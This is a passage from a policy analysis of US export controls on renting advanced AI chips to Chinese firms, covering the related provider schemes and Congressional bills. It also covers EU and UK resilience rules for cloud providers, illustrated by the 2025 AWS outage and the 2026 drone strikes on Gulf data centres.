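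A customer could also stretch the exemption without lying. Modern recommenders can use large language models to interpret what a shopper wants. An online retailer could add a chat assistant that answers general questions and suggests things to buy, then call the whole assistant a recommender. The underlying model might be as capable as one that BIS would want to restrict, and nothing would stop the retailer from giving a copy to another part of its parent company.

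If a company rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,300 for recommendations, which are exempt, the data centre would need a licence only if those 1,300 count toward the threshold, because the other 700 fall below it. If exempt chips do not count, a company with a large recommendation business could use almost 758 H100s at each provider for other work without a licence, and the recommendation business would give it a commercial explanation for the size of its account.

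BIS could narrow the exemption by requiring customers to keep recommenders on separate machines and an auditor to confirm how customers use them. Limiting the size of any language model inside a recommender would also help, though someone would have to inspect the model to enforce the limit.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, meaning goods, software and technology. It also covers certain activities of Americans, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. An ordinary rental of computing power by a Malaysian company to a Chinese one is neither an item nor an American's activity.

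BIS's best answer is that it regulates the chip, which is certainly an item, rather than the rental. It only attaches a condition about how the recipient will use the chip. This is hard to fault for a new shipment, because the exporter is sending a controlled product abroad and BIS has for decades refused exports based on their intended use.

The Japanese operator has a better argument. It could say that it used the chips to rent out computing power before the Beijing company arrived and still does. On this view neither the end use nor the end user has changed, because the operator is the user and has only gained another customer. BIS would reply that the end use is what the chips are doing and for whom. The statutory words allow either reading, and the operator could cite BIS's position since 2009 that computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

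The Malaysian operator's argument is even stronger, because nothing happened to its chips after the rule took effect. That may be why BIS threatened the operator's future supply, since BIS can refuse the next shipment even if it has no power over an existing rental.

A company would have trouble testing these arguments in court. Businesses usually challenge federal rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from it in the 2018 law. The exemption also allowed BIS to put the rule into force before hearing any comments. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted outside its statute altogether or violated the Constitution. Many operators would also hesitate to sue the agency that decides whether they get more chips.

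### The dispute about earlier rentals

The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects in which Chinese companies had remote access. These raise the question of whether some of those projects needed a licence even before November 2026.

BIS describes its older control as requiring a licence to export chips "for entities headquartered in" China and the other countries, and the word "for" could be read in two ways. If it covers only chips that a seller delivers to a Chinese company, an independent data centre could lawfully buy chips and rent them to Alibaba. If it also covers chips that a data centre bought because Alibaba had promised to rent them, some earlier sales may have been illegal. The second reading would be especially problematic for projects in which the Chinese customer paid in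 advance and the provider then ordered the hardware.

Wiley gives the conventional account that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from offering this kind of remote access. Moolenaar said the rule would close "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", which also suggests that such access had been legal. His wording has no legal force, but it shows how lawmakers who favoured the rule understood the earlier law.

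A finding that past sales were illegal would affect more than the original seller. Export law forbids people to use or service an item when they know that somebody broke the rules in supplying it. A data centre could have bought its machines in good faith and still need permission to repair them. The relief that BIS gave to "bona fide operators" in May 2026 would then matter much more, as would the meaning of that phrase, which is undefined.

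### Who wrote the rule

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. BIS normally writes export-control rules itself, with advice from the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Treasury usually handles financial matters, including sanctions. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in remarks quoted by Stan.

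This probably does not make the rule invalid, because other agencies often help draft regulations and the Commerce Department issued this one in its own name. The authorship may matter more in daily practice, because BIS staff will have to decide what "indirect access" or "recommender system" means in a rule that another department drafted. Companies that want guidance may wonder whose interpretation will prevail.

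The announcement could also have been meant to assign responsibility. BIS had spent the previous eighteen months promising a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule while senators pressed the administration over chips that had reached China. The public statement that the White House and the Treasury took over could mean either that the president wanted quick action or that he was dissatisfied with the agency.

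### What Congress may add

The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority by adding remote access to the activities that the 2018 law allows the government to control. BIS could then require a licence when a foreign user reached a controlled chip through a network connection, including a cloud service, without having to show that an export or transfer had taken place. That could cover the Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The bill would leave BIS to decide which customers, chips and uses to restrict. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

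Lawmakers have since moved faster with other bills by attaching them to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures often try to add them to it. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved to include three export-control bills in July 2026, and that Beijing objected that the bills threatened global supply chains.

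The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act are all in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress is on track to pass new controls within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed on 3 December. The article does not list the Remote Access Security Act among these bills. The latest draft of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December.

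The AI Overwatch Act may cover some of the same ground. Its main purpose is to stop companies from selling chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, secured its place in the bill. Faisal adds that the Act also addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales, according to Faisal. The evidence for the remote-access clause is weaker than the evidence that the Act is in the bill, because it comes from a single news report written before the House released its final text.

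If that language becomes law, restrictions on rented chips will be harder to undo. In May 2025, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement, four months after publishing it. BIS could do the same with section 744.24, but it could not ignore a statute so easily.

The other two bills affect providers less directly. The Chip Security Act is about tracking chips after export. The Match Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

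The Megaspeed case has helped all three. Jensen Huang testified before the Senate on the day Scott approved the bills, and The Business Times reports that bipartisan criticism of Huang persuaded lawmakers to support the package. A federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies. But inclusion in the House's text does not guarantee that a measure will become law. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

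## Which providers get easier access to chips

The US government wants cloud providers to refuse some customers, but it also depends on them to sell American technology to everyone else. In the press release for the November 2026 rule, BIS said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". A provider that the government trusts can do both, so several US schemes have offered such providers chips with less paperwork. The requirements for earning that trust have changed a good deal in two years.

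| Scheme | What the provider gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre programme, October 2024 | Customer lists, security plans, regular reports and access for US inspectors | Chips for approved sites without a licence for each shipment |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Strict security and limits on where it puts its chips | An allowance separate from the host country's quota |
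| Sales to China, January 2026 | Customer checks and controls on remote users | Case-by-case review of the seller's licence application |
| United Arab Emirates list, July 2026 | A US headquarters or, for two Emirati companies, a deadline to become American | Chips in the Emirates without a licence |
| Exemption in five countries, November 2026 | A US headquarters, with reports from the exporter | Chips in those countries without a licence |

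### Approving a data centre in advance

BIS created a data-centre version of its validated end user programme in October 2024. It covered countries, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), that were not under a US arms embargo but where advanced chips needed a licence. A data centre there might need dozens of shipments as it grew, and under ordinary licensing an exporter had to wait for permission each time. Under the programme, officials would investigate the data centre once, and exporters could then ship it chips and most other controlled equipment it needed without a separate licence for each shipment.

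Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), a provider's application must list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it, and disclose any dealings with organisations on US restricted lists. The provider must also explain who can enter the building, who can log in to the machines, how it separates its tenants' accounts, how much computing power each type of use requires, and how it keeps banned suppliers' equipment out of its network. A committee from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then decides on the application.

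The provider's own government must also assure the US government that the technology will be used safely. A well-run company may therefore not qualify for easier access if its government refuses.

An approved provider must keep count of its chips, tell BIS every six months who its customers are and what they use the machines for, and allow American officials to inspect the site. BIS can also set conditions for each provider, such as a ban on supplying computing power above a certain amount to "entities or countries of concern". BIS was therefore prepared to make limits on remote access a condition of faster chip supply two years before the November rule.

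The approval covers named sites in one country. A provider can't pass the chips to another company there, and BIS can suspend or withdraw its status at any time. An applicant that is refused can still seek ordinary licences. BIS expected only about ten applications, so it seems to have designed the programme for a few large projects.

### Universal and national status under the AI Diffusion Rule

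Three months later the Biden administration tried to extend the idea worldwide. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have been exempt from licensing. Most other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a quota, while China and the rest of the third tier faced a presumption of refusal.

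Providers could avoid the quotas through two kinds of approval. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could seek universal status, which would have let them build almost anywhere outside the third tier without applying again, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, could seek national status, which gave them an allowance in one country at a time.

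BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* uses an imaginary company, ABC, to explain how chips are counted. While ABC has no special status, every chip it receives under a licence counts against its host country's quota. Once ABC gains national status, its chips count against its own allowance instead.

A government that wanted a big cluster could get one provider approved, and that provider could then buy more than five times as many chips as the quota allowed all the country's other buyers combined.

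In return, providers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security standard for unclassified cloud data, and further rules on staff, suppliers and ownership. BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply, since different companies might own the building, guard it and run the machines. If the owner could not vouch for everything itself, it had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could demand written assurances from them.

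Universal status also limited where a provider could locate its controlled computing power. A provider had to keep at least 75% in the United States and the allied countries, and an American provider had to keep at least half in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). No more than 7% could go to any single country outside the allied group, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

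An American provider with chips equal to a million H100s could put up to 250,000 outside the allied countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group. It would therefore need at least four countries to use its full share. Even 70,000 is more than the quota for a whole country. The percentages kept most of the computing power at home while allowing a very large provider to build abroad on a scale that few local companies could match.

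Universal status gave small providers almost no benefit. A provider with 20,000 chips could place only 1,400 in a single country outside the allied group, fewer than the approximately 1,700 that any company there could buy each year under the rule's allowance for small orders. Universal status allowed more than that only for providers with more than 24,000 chips.

None of this took effect, because BIS abandoned the rule after protests "from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement but later gave up on it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress the bureau would write other rules instead.

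### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 rule, which formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, also introduced a narrower control. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these five because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach a forbidden user, and the commerce secretary can add other countries.

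Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are based in the United States. The exemption depends on reports to the government, which the exporter has to make, according to Morrison Foerster. For example, a server maker shipping to Microsoft in Malaysia would report the sale, and Microsoft would need no special status.

Suppose Oracle and a Malaysian company each order 20,000 chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor. Both have guards, check their customers and have no Chinese tenants. Oracle's supplier can ship once it has met the reporting conditions, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. If Oracle later wanted to rent 1,000 of its chips to a company in Beijing, it too would need a licence, because the exemption does not apply to section 744.24, the control on serving Chinese customers.

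A Japanese or British provider in Johor would go through the same licensing process as the Malaysian one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could probably have sought universal status on the same basis as an American company if it met the security conditions. The November exemption is simpler but excludes providers from allied countries.

Local companies may be able to benefit from the exemption. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", so a shipment might qualify if a Malaysian company owned the machines and an American one used all of them. If BIS accepts that reading, Malaysian companies would have a strong reason to become landlords and suppliers to American providers rather than compete with them for customers.

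### Selling to China after American buyers

In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, which gave Chinese cloud providers a limited chance to buy them. The seller applies for the licence, but many of the promises it must make concern the buyer and the buyer's customers.

According to Baker McKenzie, the seller must first certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the sale will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for use in the United States. The second condition is hard to verify because a foundry such as TSMC divides its production among many customers and its plans change. BIS also caps shipments to China at half of those to American users, so purchases by US hyperscalers raise the amount the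 seller can offer their Chinese rivals.

Before each shipment, an independent US-based laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips match the application. This helps prevent sellers from shipping a faster chip under a slower one's name, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chips.

BIS relies on conditions for the buyer, which must secure the building and screen its remote users. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that no customer will transfer a model's weights to a user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. BIS is trying to control the trained model as well as the hardware. But a weights file is easy to copy, and an American chip company has few ways to find out what a customer of Alibaba's cloud did with one.

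The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to ship the same chips from a third country, or to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, still face a presumption of refusal. A Beijing company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in China than for one abroad, even though US inspectors might find the one abroad easier to visit.

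The reason may be money. On the day the policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips made abroad. Most are made in Taiwan, so the tariff applies when they pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump had said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, and Baker McKenzie interprets the policy and the tariff together as carrying out that plan.

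The tariff does not apply to chips imported to support the American technology supply chain, and the proclamation exempts chips for use in US data centres. Without these exemptions, Amazon or Microsoft would have paid 25% more for an imported H200 in Virginia, and a tax meant for sales to China would have fallen on the providers that the US government most wants to expand.

The GAIN AI Act, which senators tried to attach to the defence bill in 2025, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that November that two cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, supported it. Both buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and had an obvious interest in getting priority. Nvidia opposed the bill, arguing that it already served its American customers and that the law would restrict competition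 abroad.

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers a chance to claim the chips. Congress left it out of the final bill, but a month later the January policy included a weaker version of the idea. Under that policy, American buyers have to rely on the seller's certification that nobody in the United States is waiting for the chips.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The most generous scheme is in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to work together on AI, beginning with a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the data centre is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building the site. The partners announced that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the first cluster.

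BIS added the agreement's chip provisions to its export rules on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries, which would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips. But it kept the requirement for everyone except the organisations on a new list, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only UAE companies on it are G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and to keep it they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again.

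Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define that phrase. It could mean moving the head office to the United States, registering a new parent company there or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. American owners might give US authorities real influence over the company, while a new head office could leave the same people in control in Abu Dhabi. Moving the head office might also help the company under the five-country rule, which exempts any company headquartered in the United States.

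Either G42 or an American company can own the chips, but the company receiving them and all the end users must be on the list. An Emirati firm that is not listed can ask to join, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS has promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but has not put MGX on the list.

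The words "all end users" probably do not exclude most cloud customers. A bank in Dubai that rents machines from Core42 never receives a chip, and BIS has long treated renting as a service, so the end user is most likely Core42 itself. If every customer had to be on the list, Core42 could hardly run a public cloud.

The same reasoning worried critics in July, because one of those customers could have been a Chinese company. They feared that Beijing could end up renting the computing power, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and said the decision would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). His company had the most to gain from the new rule, but it also had a reason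 to be careful, because its approval was due to expire in nine months.

The November rule has since addressed much of the criticism. The July list never overrode BIS's restrictions on particular uses and users, which now include section 744.24. G42 would therefore need a licence for a large rental to a Chinese company despite being on the list.

It is less clear who checks compliance. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and G42 set out its own assurance framework in February 2026. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies had already designed rules on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion to satisfy earlier American approvals, and expects these rules to influence what Washington asks of others in the region. But the July notice does not require a half-yearly list of customers, as the 2024 programme did, or anything similar. Unless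 an earlier approval requires such reports, BIS would have to ask for the information or send its officer to inspect.

The UAE is offering other things in return for its access. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's military partnership with the United States, its promise to prevent diversion and its commitment to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. Investing in the United States does not stop chips in the UAE from being diverted, but it helps to explain why the UAE got a list of its own while Malaysia, which also hosts many American data centres, got a licence requirement.

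### Whether these rules favour the largest American providers

The lists of approved companies give some providers easier access to chips than others. CoreWeave is American, but it is not among the eight companies approved for the UAE. It can apply and may well succeed, but Amazon and Microsoft are already building. Nebius, which is headquartered in Amsterdam, can't use the exemption in Malaysia. A local firm may lose a customer simply because only an American competitor can promise a delivery date.

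The security conditions also favor large providers, even when they apply to everyone. A hyperscaler that already sells to the US government has staff who know the federal standards, and it can spread the cost of an application over hundreds of thousands of chips. A provider with 2,000 chips would need much of the same expertise.

The best defense of giving American providers easier access is that the US government can enforce its rules against them. If Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary rents chips to a forbidden user, US investigators can demand records from the parent company in Washington state, and prosecutors can charge its managers. They would need Malaysia's help to do the same to a Malaysian company. The Bureau of Industry and Security is also short of staff, so it makes sense for officials to spend less time on a handful of companies they know well and more on unfamiliar buyers.

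Still, a US headquarters does not prove that a company is careful. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged plotters filled a site with dummy servers carrying genuine-looking serial numbers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The charges are unproven, and Super Micro makes servers rather than renting them out. But one of the accused was an executive, and the threat of American prosecution apparently did not deter him.

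On this point the 2024 programme was better designed than its successors. It required any provider, American or not, to report how it protected its chips and whom it served, and to keep reporting this. The November exemption depends on where a provider has its head office. BIS can check that much more quickly, and for a company such as Google it may be nearly as good a test. But BIS learns very little from the head office location of a small American start-up with few staff and a foreign investor, and a careful Malaysian provider gets no credit for its record until someone at BIS reads its licence application.

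A fairer version would let foreign providers earn the exemption. BIS could offer it to any company that reported its customers twice a year and accepted inspections, and could withdraw it after a violation. This would take more BIS staff time, at least at first, and the agency would have to accept having less power over a foreign company if something went wrong.

Under the exemption, a university in Kuala Lumpur can still rent advanced chips from an American provider's local data centre, but it becomes harder for Malaysians to own such chips. A government that wants a national cloud may mind this more than a university that only needs to train a model.

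### What host governments can do

In July 2025, well before the November requirement, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving American AI chips through the country needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This gave officials a legal basis for stopping a shipment even if the chips were not on Malaysia's own list of strategic goods.

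The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia but not chips that Chinese companies rent there. Such rentals were lawful under US rules at the time and brought Malaysia investment. Malaysia could therefore address American complaints about smuggling while keeping the rental business. Sixteen months later BIS restricted both, which suggests that the permit had not satisfied Washington or that Washington's concerns had changed.

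Singapore has relied more on investigators and courts, as in its inquiry into Megaspeed and its separate server prosecution. Such cases can deter local companies, but they also draw attention to chip diversion. Countries that look harder for diverted chips will find more of them, so if Washington judges countries by the number of scandals, it will punish the ones that cooperate.

A host government could seek better terms by offering the assurances the 2024 programme asked for, such as inspections by US officials and stronger export controls. It could also seek an agreement like the UAE's, which Morgan Lewis expects to be the template for other Gulf states and strategic partners. But few of these countries can match the UAE's offer. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, while Indonesia or Thailand would have to rely mainly on the quality of their enforcement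 in negotiations.

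## Rules that treat cloud providers as essential services

Export officials care mainly about whom a cloud provider serves, while the regulators of banks, hospitals and other essential services care more about what happens to its customers if it stops working. When every bank ran its own computers, a fault at one usually didn't affect the others. Many banks now rent computing from the same few providers, so one fault can stop several of them at once.

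Britain's dependence extends well beyond banking. According to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, 62% of large British businesses rely on data-centre services, and ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a database service called DynamoDB failed in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A region is a group of data centres in one area, and Northern Virginia is AWS's most popular one. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail too.

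The machines had not broken down, but programs could not find them. Programs reach DynamoDB through the domain name system, which converts a service's name into the addresses of its machines, and Amazon uses automated software to keep those addresses up to date. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) traces the outage to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. One process was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database's name with no addresses.

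According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day. DynamoDB's own errors ended by 2:40 a.m., but the services that relied on it took much longer to recover. Some load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many machines, had connection errors from 5:30 a.m. until 2:09 p.m.

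An AWS outage in 2025 affected 141 of the company's services, according to IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025*. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that it also affected numerous financial firms in Britain. A British bank could keep its accounts on machines in London and still lose a service because one of its suppliers relied on machines in Virginia. The failure did not involve advanced chips, so a provider can be critical in this sense without owning any.

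### How financial regulators designate a provider

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators supervise technology companies they do not license. Three European authorities share the work, one each for banks, insurers and securities markets. They first collected the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then assessed how much the financial system relied on each supplier and how easily its customers could replace it.

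On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the European companies SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list also includes data-centre operators and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

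Each designated company answers to a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. Under the Act, the overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the company withholds information or refuses an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover every day for up to six months. A company with a turnover of $120 billion a year could owe up to about $3.3 million a day. The overseer cannot fine a company for declining to follow a recommendation, but national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend their use of its service.

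In Britain the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the supplier and the financial regulators. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover European or British subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

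These four must follow six general rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the principles that already bind financial firms. They must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The regulators can publicly censure a provider or restrict its business with financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

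The strongest sanction in both systems is hard to use, because ordering banks to leave AWS would cause much of the disruption that its designation was meant to prevent. Regulators will probably have to rely on inspections, persuasion and the providers' fear of bad publicity.

The British regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, and banks remain responsible for their own suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI providers and the cloud providers by the end of the year. The July list contains no specialist AI developer, though the Treasury can add companies at any time.

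### Britain's plan for data centres and critical suppliers

Hospitals can be as exposed to data centre failures as banks. In July 2022 two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heatwave, which took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals. The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. Two years later the government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water and energy, but the new status came with no minimum standard for security or resilience.

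The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), now before Parliament, would make data centres an essential service under regulations that already cover energy, transport and health. This would apply to sites that supply at least one megawatt to their computing equipment, or at least ten megawatts if the site serves only its owner.

Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and take proportionate measures against cyberattacks and physical failures. They would have to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would then have to warn customers the incident had probably harmed. Ofcom could enter buildings, interview staff and impose fines, including daily ones.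 As introduced, the bill set the maximum fine at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

The one-megawatt limit in Ofcom's rules could exclude small British sites that hold important AI clusters. Two of Nvidia's newest racks exceed the US threshold for serving Chinese companies but draw only a fraction of a megawatt.

Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, gave a partial answer to this kind of problem in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). He said that capacity was only a "proxy" for importance, and that smaller data centres supplying essential services could come under the bill's separate power over critical suppliers. Regulators could use this power to designate an individual company if its failure might disrupt an essential service and seriously affect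 the economy or daily life. That would cover a small data centre on which a hospital depends, but probably not one that only trains models for an AI developer.

The bill is not yet law. MPs considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to examine the MPs' changes on 7 December. In *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK’s critical suppliers*, Slaughter and May expected the bill to become law in early 2027, with companies probably having until 2028 to comply.

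| System | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 | Strongest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | 19 technology suppliers to finance | In force | Daily fines for withholding information; suspension of use by financial firms |
| UK critical third parties | Four cloud providers to finance | In force | Public censure; limits on serving financial firms |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Larger data centres and individually chosen suppliers | Before Parliament | Fines, including daily ones |

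Some peers think the bill does too little. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that in November the Lords' National Resilience Committee called the bill's scope "limited". The bill does not cover most of the public sector. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records the government's position in a debate: "we regulate only where we must".

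### What the providers object to

Microsoft (2026) supported the bill's aims in evidence to the MPs examining it, but complained of duplicate regulation. Microsoft runs many data centres only to deliver its own cloud services. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, already regulates those services, and Ofcom would regulate the buildings. Since July the financial regulators have also overseen part of the same business, so Microsoft could have to report a single power failure to several authorities.

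Microsoft wants Parliament to exempt data centres that exist only to support another regulated service. This would cut paperwork but also remove some of the country's largest data centres from Ofcom's supervision and leave the Information Commissioner to assess their generators and cooling. A shared reporting form would solve more of the problem at less risk. The bill tells regulators to coordinate when several of them designate the same critical supplier, unless the burden on a regulator would be disproportionate to the benefits. Microsoft reasonably asks who would decide whether the burden is disproportionate.

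Microsoft also wants regulators to consult the customer before they designate a supplier. A hospital, for example, might use two suppliers so that either could take over from the other. Microsoft argues that designating one without considering the other could disrupt the hospital's plans.

The sharpest disagreement is over near misses. The bill would count an event as an incident if it was capable of causing harm, and Microsoft warns that a provider could have to report each of the millions of automated login attempts it blocks every day. The government replies that operators would have to report only significant incidents, and that later regulations would define "significant". That should exclude routine blocked logins, but Microsoft points out that staff would still have to decide which events qualified.

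The government has the better case on data centres. If a site loses its main power supply and two of its three generators, but the third keeps everything running, no customer notices, and the operator might have nothing to report under Microsoft's proposal. A regulator would learn a lot from a report of that failure, particularly if other sites had bought the same generators. VIRTUS Data Centres takes a middle position in its *Written Evidence to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Committee* (2026), accepting incident reports for "genuinely systemic risks".

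### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged that one too. Amazon confirmed all three incidents and warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company described structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting in a statement quoted in Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*.

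AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up. The UAE region has three, and the strikes disabled two of them at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers had planned for a fire or a power cut in one zone, and many who had followed the standard advice to spread their work across zones still lost service.

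About 60 AWS services were down on the first day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The number later passed 109, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the businesses affected.

The immediate government response came from the fire services, which shut off power to one site and its generators while they contained the blaze, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. Amazon worked with local authorities on safety, but restoring services was largely up to the company and its customers.

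Recovery took far longer than in Virginia. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report* still listed Bahrain as unavailable. Amazon had suspended billing in both regions and expected repairs to "take several months".

Continuity laws cannot prevent drone attacks, but regulators can require banks to keep a working copy of their systems somewhere the same war is unlikely to reach. AWS leaves it to customers to arrange these distant backups. The backups may conflict with other national rules, because a bank that must keep its customers' data in the country cannot move it abroad when its home region fails.

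### What advanced chips add to the risk

The services that failed in the Gulf were mostly ordinary ones, such as storage, databases and rented machines. A data centre full of advanced chips would be harder to replace. A 100-megawatt site would hold about 76,000 H100s, worth about $3 billion assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server. Insurance could cover the cost but would not shorten the wait for new chips, and a local provider in a country such as Malaysia would also need a new US export licence.

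Customers training large models would also struggle to move their work. A developer using 50,000 linked chips to train a model would need another cluster of similar size, and other customers have usually rented such clusters already. A bank's website would be easier to move because it can run on a few ordinary servers, which the provider usually has to spare in another region.

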